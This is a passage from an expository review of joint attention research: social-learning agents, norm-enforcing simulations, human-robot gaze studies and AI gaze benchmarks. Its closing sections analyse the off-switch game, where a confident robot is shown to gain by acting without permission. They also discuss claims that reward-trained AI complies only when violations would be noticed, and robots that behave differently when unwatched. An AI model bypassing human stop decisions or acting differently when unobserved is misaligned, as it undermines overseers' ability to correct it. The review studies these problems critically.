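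Beliefs matter more when a partner has missed something. Suppose Ana puts her keys on a shelf and someone moves them to a drawer while her back is turned. When she turns around and looks at the shelf, a robot that reads only her present attention can predict that she will go there. To know that she needs help, it also has to infer that she still thinks the keys are on the shelf, which it can do if it remembers that she wasn't looking when they were moved. The robot uses her attention as evidence of her belief, so it needs to infer both.

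*SpatialToM* (2026) includes tests of this kind for AI models. In one, an agent sees an object and then turns away while someone moves it, and the model has to predict which way the agent will turn to find it. In another, two agents take turns looking into closed containers. The model plays one of them and must work out which containers the other agent thinks the model knows are empty, which depends on whether that agent could see the model looking. The second test is much closer to joint attention than anything in Long's games, because the model has to keep track of when its partner noticed it looking. The model can then leave out information that its partner already knows they share.

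None of these experiments shows that predicting a partner's attention helps an agent that already has a good model of the partner's goals and beliefs. To test this, researchers could train otherwise identical agents on the same observations to infer a partner's attention, goals, beliefs or some combination of them. They would also need games in which these do not always match, for example because a partner looks at one thing while reaching for another.

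Better inference about a partner may also matter less than caring about its welfare. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) describes agents that predict their partner's behaviour and give weight to the partner's welfare. Learning about the partner during play helped cooperation modestly in borderline cases, but it couldn't replace caring about the partner. In the stag hunt, Ana could accept a lower probability that Ben would come if she cared about his catch too. Reading Ben's attention can help her estimate that probability, but it doesn't change how high it has to be for her to hunt stag.

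## Simulations in which agents learn from experts and from punishment

An ordinary reinforcement learner may learn nothing from watching an expert, whereas a toddler may learn how jars open by watching her father open one, even if she gets no jam. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why with an agent that must pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal. The agent gets a reward only at the goal, so it gets none for watching an expert in the same room open the door and go through, after which the door closes.

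A common training method adjusts the agent's network after each attempt by

Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Rₜ

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the move the agent made at step t, given what it observed, ∇ log π is the adjustment that would make this move more probable, and Rₜ is the reward that came afterwards. If the agent didn't reach the goal, every Rₜ is 0 and so is the sum, which leaves the network unchanged even though the agent has seen how to open the door.

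Lee and colleagues trained beginners that could compare their attention maps with an expert's. The agents that Ndousse and colleagues trained could only watch the expert, but they also had to predict their next observation. If the network predicts that a door will stay shut and the expert opens it, training corrects the error whether or not there is a reward. To predict well, the network has to learn what the expert tends to do, although nobody tells it which part of the image is another agent.

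The main test was a game with three identical tiles that agents had to visit in a hidden order. The first tile always earned 1 point, each correct one after that earned another, and a wrong one lost 1.5. After the first tile, a guess is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 points on average. Agents that trained alone, or beside experts but without the added task, learned to stop after one tile. With the task, agents in some runs ended up scoring higher than the experts, while those in others learned nothing. The successful agents waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties for its mistakes, and then followed it. When there was no penalty for wrong tiles, agents didn't come to rely on experts.

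The agents may not have needed to predict the expert, since they also improved when the added task was only to reconstruct the current observation. The paper's text says prediction worked better, but a caption says agents trained with reconstruction beat the experts in four runs out of five. If reconstruction is enough, the agents may just have needed a better representation of the scene. They also had some help choosing whom to follow, because agents turned from red to blue as they earned points.

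Agents that had learned to use experts did well with new experts in an unfamiliar maze, where agents trained alone or on recorded demonstrations did poorly. But agents trained with experts could become dependent on them. After about 500,000 games with experts, one agent got worse at playing alone if it kept training only with them, but not if three-quarters of its later practice was solo.

### Following, then remembering

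Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, wanted agents to remember an expert's demonstration after the expert had left. Their agents moved around a hilly three-dimensional world and had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. With five spheres, an agent that picks an order at random has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. During training, the expert was a program that knew the order, and it disappeared and reappeared at random.

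The network also had to predict the expert's position relative to the agent, a task that Bhoopchand and colleagues call an attention loss. The training program used the expert's true position only to check the prediction, so the finished agent didn't need that information.

To measure how much an agent learned from the expert, they used

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ (A_half − A_solo) / E

where E is the expert's score and the others are the agent's scores with the expert there throughout, absent throughout, or there for the first half only. Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores 0 alone. If it can only follow, it scores 20 and 10 with the expert's help, so CT is 0.75. If it also remembers the route, it scores 20 both times and CT is 1.

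In a simple world, CT rose to 0.75 as agents learned to follow the expert, and then to nearly 1 as they learned to remember what it had shown them. CT later fell towards 0 while their scores kept rising, because they had learned to find the order of the spheres by trial and error. Making the worlds gradually harder kept the agents learning from the expert.

Without the attention loss, agents treated the expert as background noise and scored 0 on average over ten runs, no better than agents that had never had an expert. This is the clearest evidence from these simulations that learning from others can depend on attending to them. The evidence would be stronger with a control in which agents had to predict the position of something else, such as the nearest sphere, since any extra task might have improved the network. Bhoopchand and colleagues compare the attention loss to infants' early bias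 towards attending to people. They add that a simpler world or a better learning method might make the loss unnecessary, and Ndousse's agents did learn without a task that singled out the expert.

The agent kept track of where the expert was, but the expert followed its route without regard to the agent, so none of this is joint attention. The children in the squeaky toy experiment seem to have considered what a demonstration left out, but the agent had no reason to do so because the expert was not teaching.

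The agents copied very faithfully. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit went in the expert's direction, even though each order also worked in reverse. But the agents also copied bad demonstrations, and kept to the wrong route after the expert had left. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022), an earlier version of the study, describes an agent that kept following an expert that started correctly and went wrong halfway, although the agent lost points for wrong spheres. By contrast, some 18-month-olds have stuck to their own way of turning on a light after an adult showed them another. The agents had trained only with near-perfect experts, and Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest adding unreliable ones so that agents learn whom to copy.

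The agents could also learn from recordings of a human player, but the recordings came from only one person, a member of the research team. Finding a route is also a narrow test. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) introduces a more open-ended world for this kind of research.

### Practice at punishing

Agents can also learn from others' reactions. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) put eight agents at a time in a field of coloured berries worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and a hundred steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. By then it had usually eaten many other berries, and in groups without rules agents never learned which colour to avoid.

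In other groups the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one appeared in a different colour to the other agents, but not to itself, until another agent zapped it with a beam.

| | Agent that zaps | Agent that is hit | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target has broken a taboo | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Target has not | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The group loses 20 points even when a punishment is justified. But a poisoned agent loses 3 points on every later berry, so a punishment that prevents one poisoning makes up for that loss after seven berries. Agents in these groups learned to avoid the poison, and the groups earned more than those without rules.

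A third set of groups had a second taboo, on a harmless berry, which Köster and colleagues call a "silly rule". Agents in these groups learned to avoid the poison faster, even though the rule had no direct benefit, and for a while in the middle of training their groups earned the most. The advantage was statistically significant in three of the ten periods the researchers compared, and in two after they corrected for making ten comparisons.

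Their explanation is that agents have no reason to obey until others have learned to spot and chase offenders. A second taboo gives agents more offenders to practise on, and the skill of punishing them works for any rule, whereas agents have to learn to avoid each berry separately. Among groups with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance. In a 2020 version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, the second taboo tended to help more in crowded fields, perhaps because agents saw more offences there.

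The experiment doesn't show where norms come from, because the researchers chose the taboos and rewarded agents for enforcing them. Three-year-olds who correct a puppet get no such external reward, though they may find correcting someone rewarding in itself.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the agents settle on a rule themselves. Whenever one agent had a chance to punish another by zapping it, a public record showed what the first agent saw and whether it zapped. Each agent used the record to train a classifier, a network that estimated the probability that others would punish what the agent was looking at. The agent then got a bonus for zapping when the estimate was at least 0.5 and a penalty, usually twice as large, for zapping when it was lower. The bonus gave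 agents a motive to punish whatever the group punished.

In one game, agents could plant red, green or blue berries, and a colour grew faster the more of the field it covered. Half the agents got double reward from red berries and the other half from green. All of them would gain by agreeing on a colour, but each would gain more by eating while others planted. Agents with the classifier came closer to agreeing than ordinary agents and earned more on average. They didn't zap more often, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped and when.

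Some groups settled on blue, which was nobody's favourite. If agents happen to plant blue early on and zap those that don't, the classifiers learn that the group wants blue, and the bonus strengthens the habit. A red field of the same size would have doubled the reward for half the agents and left the rest no worse off. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their method might produce only harmful or unfair norms.

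In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, agents that learned only from punishments they saw firsthand did better than ordinary agents but worse than those with the public record. Although a public record is a little like the classroom remark that turns a fact into common knowledge, this one may have helped only by giving each classifier more examples, since the agents didn't work out what others knew.

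The researchers also had to stop the classifiers from learning partway through training, because otherwise the gains faded. One possible reason is that once nobody breaks a rule, the network gets no new examples of violations and stops punishing them. Freezing the classifiers solves this but probably makes a bad norm harder to drop.

*Rethinking Norm Psychology* proposes that children protest at a broken rule mainly because unexpected behaviour is unpleasant to watch. If so, they can protest without any idea of a "we", just as an agent with a classifier and a bonus can.

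### Norms among language models

Much recent work on artificial norms uses agents built on large language models, which have already learned much about norms from human writing. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a survey, describes groups of such agents that settled on shared conventions without central direction. The groups sometimes developed strong biases towards one option even though the individual agents had none, much as chance could lead Vinitsky's agents to blue. Another survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes work by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents developed metanorms, punishing those who failed to punish, through conversation alone.

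Language models may be less flexible than this suggests. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents prompted to be altruistic or selfish could punish one another, propose norms and vote on them. They tended to keep following the norm they started with. With some models, the population collapsed early whatever the starting norm, because the agents couldn't adapt to a harsh environment.

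It is also hard to tell when such a group has a norm at all. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, point out that all the animals in a dry place may drink at the same water hole without having a norm about it. They propose three tests that don't depend on what goes on inside the agents:

- Does behaviour in the group become more alike?
- Does the pattern disappear when members can no longer reward or punish each other, or did it at least depend on this earlier?
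- Can similar groups settle on different patterns?

Köster's taboos fail the third test because the researchers fixed them in advance. Vinitsky's groups pass it, but applying the second test would require switching off the beam after training to see whether the groups kept to their colour.

Anagnou and Salge's example from reinforcement learning is a study by Calvano and colleagues, in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the programs settled on different prices. They needed neither shared attention nor a sense of "we" to enforce a pattern that harmed customers, although Tomasello would presumably not call that pattern a norm.

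Anagnou and Salge also object that many studies of language models state in the prompt what the agents have to gain or lose, so these studies can't show what the models would act on by themselves. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) likewise warns against treating similar behaviour as proof of a norm. It removes, in turn, agents' information about how others behave and their choice of whom to deal with. Removing the information comes closest to testing what attention to others contributes.

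### Obeying when nobody is watching

People sometimes follow a norm for its own sake and sometimes because they benefit from doing so. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring the difference by how much a person's compliance depends on outside rewards. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that AI systems trained by reward will tend to comply only conditionally. Training can reward or penalise only the behaviour it scores, so it favours systems that obey where a violation would be noticed. The training record can't show what they do elsewhere. The paper concludes that designers should remove forbidden actions from an agent's options instead of relying on it to refrain.

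One of Köster's tests seems to count against this. The researchers put trained agents alone in a room containing only one berry. The agents avoided the taboo berries, including the harmless one, although nobody was there to punish them. But they had trained with other agents, and an offender kept its changed colour until someone zapped it, so they had no opportunity to learn that an unseen offence goes unpunished.

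A fairer test would change an agent's colour only if another agent had seen it eat the harmless taboo berry. Agents that could tell where others were looking might then learn to eat the berry whenever nobody was facing them. Agents that couldn't tell would have to avoid it all the time, so they would follow the norm better.

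## Experiments that pair people with robots and AI systems

A person and a machine usually have less information about each other's attention than the simulated agents had. The person can watch where a robot turns its head or where a program moves its cursor. The machine has to infer the person's attention from camera images, speech or edits, and it may misinterpret any of them.

### A robot that looks where people point

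In *Effects of Responding to, Initiating and Ensuring Joint Attention in Human-Robot Interaction*, Huang and Thomaz (2011) had 20 students teach a humanoid robot called Simon about three objects. A student pointed at one and said, for example, that it was yellow, and later taught Simon that the yellow object was a banana. Simon sometimes failed to recognise the speech or the pointing, and if it had missed the colour, it couldn't learn the name either. With half the students, Simon looked at the object they meant if it had recognised which one, while with the others it kept looking at the student. The table gives averages per student.

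| | Simon looked at the objects | Simon looked only at the student |
|---|---|---|
| Errors while teaching | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Steps before recovering from an error | 4.0 | 22.6 |
| Unnecessary repeated labels | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Requests for confirmation | 4.5 | 9.8 |

Students could apparently tell from Simon's gaze when it had missed something, and so they made fewer errors. Huang and Thomaz report that all four differences are significant, but their averages and standard deviations support this only for errors and requests for confirmation. The figure of 4.0 steps seems to come from just two students, because hardly anyone in that group made an error.

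This gain in accuracy may have little to do with joint attention. Students could see from Simon's gaze which object the robot had recognised, but a small lamp beside each object could have shown them the same thing. Huang and Thomaz also ask whether people would react the same way if Simon responded by flashing its ears.

Their second experiment tested "ensuring joint attention", in which the robot checks that the person is attending and tries to win back their attention if not. This is closer to joint attention as defined here, but the evidence is weaker, because the 15 participants only watched videos and ranked them. In one scenario, Simon was about to explain a poster to a visitor, who walked away when their phone rang. In the full version, Simon waited for the visitor to come back and glanced at them during the talk. In another version, Simon gave the talk anyway. Fourteen of the 15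 viewers preferred the full version. Viewers also tended to think the visitor would remember more of that talk, but nobody tested a visitor's memory. Their answers may simply reflect that it seemed silly for a robot to give a talk with nobody there.

### When a robot looks at the wrong thing

In *Investigating joint attention mechanisms through spoken human–robot interaction*, Staudte and Crocker (2011) measured how much time a robot's gaze saves. They showed 48 people videos of a robot with a camera for a head, standing behind a table of coloured shapes. It said things like "The cylinder is taller than the pyramid that is pink", and viewers pressed a button to say whether this was true. There were two pyramids, so viewers couldn't be sure which one the robot meant until it named the colour. About a second before the word "pyramid", the camera turned to the pyramid the robot meant, to the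 other one, or, in a neutral version, to neither.

Viewers answered about 0.15 seconds sooner when the camera turned to the correct pyramid than in the neutral version. When it turned to the wrong one, they tended to be slower than in the neutral version, by about 0.19 seconds for true statements and 0.05 seconds for false ones, but this difference wasn't significant overall.

The time saved is small, but viewers kept following the camera even though they didn't need it for the task and it turned to the right object in only 56 per cent of all videos. They rarely looked at the robot's head once the robot started talking, so they must have noticed its movements in their peripheral vision. The robot had nothing resembling human eyes, so a robot may not need realistic eyes to show what it is attending to.

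In a second experiment, 36 other people corrected the robot's mistakes aloud. For example, if the robot said that the cylinder was taller than the brown pyramid, but it was taller only than the pink one, they could change either the colour or the comparison. The odds that they would talk about the pink pyramid were nearly ten times as high when the robot had looked at it as when the robot had looked at the brown one. Staudte and Crocker conclude that people used the robot's gaze to work out what it meant to say. But people may just have talked about whichever pyramid they had been looking at. To separate these explanations, researchers could draw attention to a pyramid with a flash of light unrelated to the robot.

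A robot on video can't detect its viewers, so this was gaze following, not joint attention. There is some evidence that a robot's cues speed up work when it is in the room with people. In a study by Breazeal and colleagues that Staudte and Crocker describe, people had to get a robot called Leonardo to switch on some buttons. They finished considerably faster when its gaze, nods and gestures showed what it had understood, mostly because they noticed misunderstandings earlier.

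### Liking a robot that follows your gaze

Staudte and Crocker describe an experiment by Kanda and colleagues in which people enjoyed an interaction with a robot more when it moved its gaze, but rated its performance lower.

García-Martínez, Gamboa-Montero and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of Responding to Joint Attention on the User Perception*, had 91 people play Odds and Evens, a finger-guessing game, against a small robot called Mini while sounds and animated pictures distracted them. About half played against a version that responded to where they were looking, and the rest against one that moved at random. Players rated the responsive robot as warmer on a scale from 1 to 5 (3.50 against 3.13), a statistically significant difference.

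The paper's abstract also reports a significant improvement in how competent the robot seemed, but only the men rated the responsive robot as significantly more competent. The averages for all players were 4.25 and 4.06, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the result appeared in only one of two subgroups, it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. García-Martínez and colleagues didn't report whether the robot's attention affected how well people played, and such an effect would have been hard to detect in a game that depends so much on luck. Three players found the responsive robot abrupt or harsh, and one of them wrote that "it feels like it's scolding you".

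Other studies have also measured mainly what people think of the robot. *Responsive Joint Attention in Human-Robot Interaction* (Pereira, Oertel and Fermoselle, 2019) did so even though its participants had a problem to solve. *Robot Faces that Follow Gaze Facilitate Attentional Engagement and Increase Their Likeability* found that people saw robots that followed their gaze as more human-like and perhaps more likeable, but left unclear whether people also responded better when those robots tried to direct their attention.

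An appealing robot may distract people from what it is meant to show them. In *Interaction With Social Robots*, 15 autistic children and 15 other children, mostly aged four or five, watched videos in which a person or a robot tried to direct their attention to a target. Both groups were more interested in the robot's face than in the person's, and spent a smaller share of their time looking at the target when the robot directed them. Researchers who measured only how much the children looked at the robot would have counted this as a success.

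### How well AI models read people's attention

Simon could identify what students were pointing at because they used a paper pointer with a printed marker. Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, might make such aids unnecessary if they can identify what people are attending to.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, tested this with 1,360 photographs of a person looking at one of two to four objects on a table. In some, his head and eyes pointed at the same object. In others, his head faced one object while his eyes turned to another. The models had to choose from a list which object he was looking at. The main study tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from 2025.

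The models did much worse than people, mainly because they judged gaze by the direction of the head, as nine-month-olds do. Zhang and colleagues ruled out low image resolution and trouble naming the objects as explanations. They suspect the training data is the cause, since head direction is a good enough guide to gaze in most photographs on the internet. They also told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning, so a model that works through the picture step by step might do better. A robot that makes this mistake would misjudge where a person is looking when they glance at something without turning towards it.

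*Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, May 2026) compared general-purpose models with specialised gaze-reading programs. The general-purpose models were far worse at marking the exact spot where someone was looking, but came much closer to the specialised programs at judging whether two people were looking at each other or sharing attention. The second task may have been easier because the models could use the rest of the scene. If two people are sitting in front of a birthday cake, a model can guess that both are looking at it without examining their eyes. Extra training on gaze substantially narrowed the gap with the specialised programs.

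*CoMind* (Gavryushin, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reports the most detailed scores for joint attention. Its data come from 80 pairs of people who cooked together while wearing glasses that filmed what was in front of them and tracked their gaze. AI models received images from both people's glasses and a transcript of the last ten seconds of conversation. They had to name the object that both people were attending to, draw a box around it in each view, and say whether an action, a look, speech, a gesture or some combination had drawn attention to it.

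| July 2026 scores | Named the object | Located it, left and right views | Identified the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple guess | 20.7% | 17.7%, 13.4% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.9% | 0.4%, 0.2% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 21.6%, 20.7% | 36.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 0.5%, 0.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 35.9% | 13.0%, 11.7% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 34.9% | 0.0%, 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, trained on these recordings | 33.2% | 15.6%, 15.0% | 45.7% |

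The simple guess is the most common answer or, for location, an average-sized box in the average position. Newer models have come out since, so these scores may understate what current AI can do.

All the models were right about the object more often than the simple guess was. But if one cook had just asked for the salt, a model could name it from the transcript without working out where anyone was looking. Removing the transcript would show how much the models relied on it. The location scores are also hard to interpret, because several are so far below those of a fixed box that the models may have answered in the wrong format. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that Qwen models have learned to give positions in an image on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

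The cue is the part of the task closest to joint attention, because it brought the two people's attention together. Without training on the recordings, no model did better than the simple guess. After training, a smaller version of Qwen3-VL reached 47.8 per cent, hardly an improvement on 46.5.

In another test, the models had to predict what one cook would do next in response to the other. Training on the recordings raised Qwen3-VL 32B's score for choosing the right verb from 13.8 to 65.1 per cent, compared with 34.3 per cent for the simple guess. The gain may partly reflect learning which verbs the researchers preferred, but models can evidently learn much of what this task requires from a few dozen recordings.

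A robot would need abilities that even a perfect score on this test would not demonstrate. Gavryushin and colleagues used only moments when they already knew that joint attention was taking place, so the models never had to detect it. The models were also judging two other people, whereas a robot helping in a kitchen would be a participant and would have to work out whether the cook had noticed that the robot had seen the salt.

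### Sharing a screen instead of a gaze

People often work with language-model agents that have no face or eyes. If a person and an agent can both change the same document or design, each can use the other's cursor movements and edits to tell what the other is working on.

In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional designers to create web pages with an agent in Figma, a design program. A small character moved around the page to show where the agent was working, and each change appeared as the agent made it. Designers could select something and say "make this larger", much as people point while they talk. The designers found the agent easy to follow, and some prepared the next part of the page while it worked.

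However, the agent couldn't distinguish the designers' changes from its own. It sometimes misinterpreted or undid what a designer had just done, so designers became reluctant to step in. The agent had no good way to tell what they were doing, even though they could see what it was attending to.

Son and colleagues then built a second agent, CLEO, which tracked the user's edits and changed its plan when they seemed relevant. Twelve designers used it over two days. In about a third of their 255 exchanges with CLEO, they worked on the page at the same time as the agent. Some finished parts of the agent's task themselves, while others copied its unfinished work and developed the copy separately.

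This suggests that people step in more when an agent takes account of what they do. But Son and colleagues built CLEO to study how people work with such an agent, not to measure whether tracking edits improves the result. They could test this by randomly assigning designers to CLEO with or without edit tracking, then comparing how long the work took and how good it was.

An edit alone also doesn't show whether the designer meant it for the agent. A designer who turns one button blue may want the agent to change all the others, or may only be trying out a colour. CLEO had to infer this from the edit and its context, but a designer could instead press a key that means "do it like this". An ostensive cue like this might prevent many misunderstandings.

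Seeing each other's work may not be enough when a team has to combine what its members know. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions in which an AI agent analysed archaeological data alone or with one or two humans simulated by the language model DeepSeek V3.2. The agent scored 0.71 out of 1 alone, slightly less with one partner, and 0.63 with two. In other sessions, the team first wrote a shared record of who knew what and agreed who had to approve which steps. With two partners, this raised the score by 0.13, to about 0.76.

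The shared record is somewhat like common knowledge, since everyone could read it and had helped write it. But the approvals may have mattered more than the record, and the improvement over the agent working alone is small. The simulated humans could see only their own past actions, a limit that real people sharing a screen would not have. The experiment is useful for deciding what to test with people, but it isn't evidence about how people behave.

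### Human attention as advice for agents

Engineers can also build ideas about human attention into agents before the agents start to learn. Liu, Ren and colleagues did this with teams of agents fighting battles in the video game StarCraft, in *Reinforcement Learning with Fuzzy Human Attention-Guided Graph for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The agents controlled different kinds of units and had to learn which teammates to take into account.

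One piece of human advice was to attend to units with little health left. The program turns this into a weight. A unit with a fifth of its health might get 0.8, and one with nine-tenths might get 0.1. Each agent then adjusts the weights:

final weight = advised weight + β × learned weight

The number β starts small and soon rises to 1, so agents mostly follow the advice at first and later rely more on what they have learned. The final weights determine how much each teammate influences an agent's choice of action.

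Agents with this advice generally won more battles than agents trained by established methods, and did better than similar agents that learned the weights from scratch. They still outperformed agents with ordinary training when Liu and colleagues mixed in unsuitable advice. This tolerance for bad advice is useful in practice, but it also suggests that some of the benefit may come from the added network rather than the advice.

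The researchers wrote a rule to represent human attention. They did not record where anyone looked, and no person played alongside the agents. The results therefore show that a sensible hint about what matters can speed up learning, but not whether human attention itself helps. Researchers could test that by replacing the rule with the recorded gaze of skilled players, who may attend to things they would never think to write down.

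### Larger and longer trials

With ten people in each group, Huang and Thomaz had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 1.3 standard deviations or more, which is very large. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate its size, as in the research on infants' gaze following.

Most of these people also met the machine only once. Staudte and Crocker's first experiment took about half an hour, and even the designers who worked with CLEO had only two days. *Examining joint attention with the use of humanoid robots*, a review of research with autistic children, includes several single-session studies. In one of them, children needed more prompts from a robot than from a person. With more time, people might get better at using a robot's gaze, or they might start to ignore it once they know how often it is wrong. They might also tire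 of a robot that seemed charming at first.

Simon and Mini followed rules that engineers had written, so these experiments provide little evidence about agents that learn joint attention through training. The experiment in which five people played with Long's agents came closer to testing this, but the players could judge the agents' attention only by how the agents moved.

The tasks also involved little risk, since a student who wrongly assumed that Simon had understood only had to repeat a label. A stag hunt with a valuable hare would be a better test of whether people rely on a robot. The robot could look at the stag, look at the stag and then at the person, or turn on a light that the person knows means it has seen the stag. If mutual awareness matters beyond knowing that the robot has seen the stag, people should choose the stag most often when the robot has also looked at them. Repeating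 the game over several weeks, with some robots that consistently hunt the stag and others that don't, would show whether people learn which robots' looks they can trust.

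## Whether reading attention makes a machine easier to correct

A machine that accepts a correction may learn nothing from it. Many robot arms give way when someone pushes them, then return to their original path when the person lets go. A machine could also have learned a great deal about what people want and still carry on when they tell it to stop.

### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

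A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to keep people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that instead aims to do what is best for a particular person but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

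Suppose the plan is worth 2 to the person with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Only the person knows which value is correct, and switching the robot off is worth 0.

Acting at once: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0

Waiting: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

Waiting is better because the person stops the plan only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

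The advantage almost disappears when the robot is confident. If it puts the probability that the plan is good at 0.99, acting is worth 1.95 and waiting 1.98, so a person who makes mistakes can tip the balance. In the paper's model of such a person, a plan worth U goes ahead with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 1, the person wrongly stops the good plan about 12 per cent of the time and lets the bad one through about 5 per cent of the time. Waiting is still worth about 1 to the unsure robot, which would get 0 by acting. The confident robot gets 1.74 by waiting and 1.95 by acting, so it does better to go ahead without permission.

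This is sensible if the robot is right to be confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is confident and wrong will bypass people when they need to stop it. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it then couldn't tell which plans were worth proposing. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when people are not fully rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what they want.

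### Silence from someone who looked away

In the off-switch game the person always answers. Real supervisors often just watch and step in if something goes wrong, so a robot may have to treat their silence as permission. Suppose the person would stop any bad plan they saw, but is watching only 90 per cent of the time. A bad plan then meets with silence when nobody is watching, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. After hearing no objection, the robot should put the probability that the plan is good at

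0.6 / (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94

This figure combines two situations. If the person was watching, silence means the plan is certainly good. If the robot knows the person had looked away, it learns nothing from the silence, and the probability stays at 0.6.

A robot that ignores attention earns an average of 1.08 per plan. One that notices when the person has looked away, and regains their attention before continuing, earns 1.2 minus the penalty for interrupting them. The difference is small because a bad plan loses only 3. If it lost 30, the robot that ignores attention would average zero, while one that stopped whenever nobody was watching would still earn 1.08. So a robot that can track attention should not treat silence as approval when the person isn't watching, especially when a mistake would be serious. Children seem to do something similar, since they explored a toy more when the person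 teaching them about it had been called away before she finished.

But tracking the person's attention may not be enough, because someone watching may not realise that the robot is waiting for an objection. Their silence is better evidence of consent if they know that the robot has noticed them watching and will go ahead unless they speak, which is close to joint attention.

People also sometimes fail to correct a robot when they are watching and know they should. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that put coloured shapes into holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm to redirect it. Half the participants had a good robot, which headed for the right hole in 75 per cent of attempts, and the others had a bad one, which did so in 25 per cent. People failed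 to correct 3 per cent of the good robot's mistakes and 11 per cent of the bad robot's. They also made more unnecessary corrections to the good robot (10 per cent against 2). The researchers suggest that people expected more of the good robot and gave the bad one the benefit of the doubt.

They advise designers to trust silence less when a robot is competent, but their own error rates suggest the opposite. The bad robot made many more mistakes and people missed a larger share of them, so about 26 per cent of its uncorrected attempts should have been failures, compared with 1 per cent for the good robot. The paper reports 4 and 7 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. How reliably silence indicates success depends on how often the robot is wrong, as well as on the person.

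### Robots that act differently when nobody is watching

In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018) built a robot that acts differently depending on whether its supervisor is watching. It learned to push a cup to a spot at the edge of a table while a person pressed "Good" or "Bad" after each push. When the person was watching, the robot often tried pushes that person hadn't seen before. When nobody was watching, it kept to pushes that had earned more approval than disapproval, if there were any.

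In simulation, with a supervisor present for 20 of 100 attempts, this robot earned 44 per cent more reward over training than one that ignored attention. With a supervisor always present, the advantage was only 6 per cent. With ten real people, this robot did somewhat better on average, but the difference was not significant. The robot also didn't have to detect attention, because the researchers decided in advance when people would watch and when they would sit behind a curtain.

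Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, point out that earlier methods treated a teacher's silence the same way whether the teacher was absent or was watching and chose not to respond. Their new robot asked for attention when it knew of no approved action for its situation and had left the person alone for long enough. Twelve people taught it to sort cups while they copied out words by hand. They copied 77.5 per cent more words and gave 48.5 per cent less feedback than with the team's 2018 method, and the robot did no worse. But the robot took only twelve actions with each method, too few to show whether it would have learned less in the long run.

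Asking at the right moment matters more when one person supervises many machines. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes this oversight as a problem of dividing scarce human attention and calls for clear rules about when an agent should pause and ask.

### When the person and the machine see different things

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code that will delete files for a user. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each. Not running it is worth 0.

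| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **User has version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **User has version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

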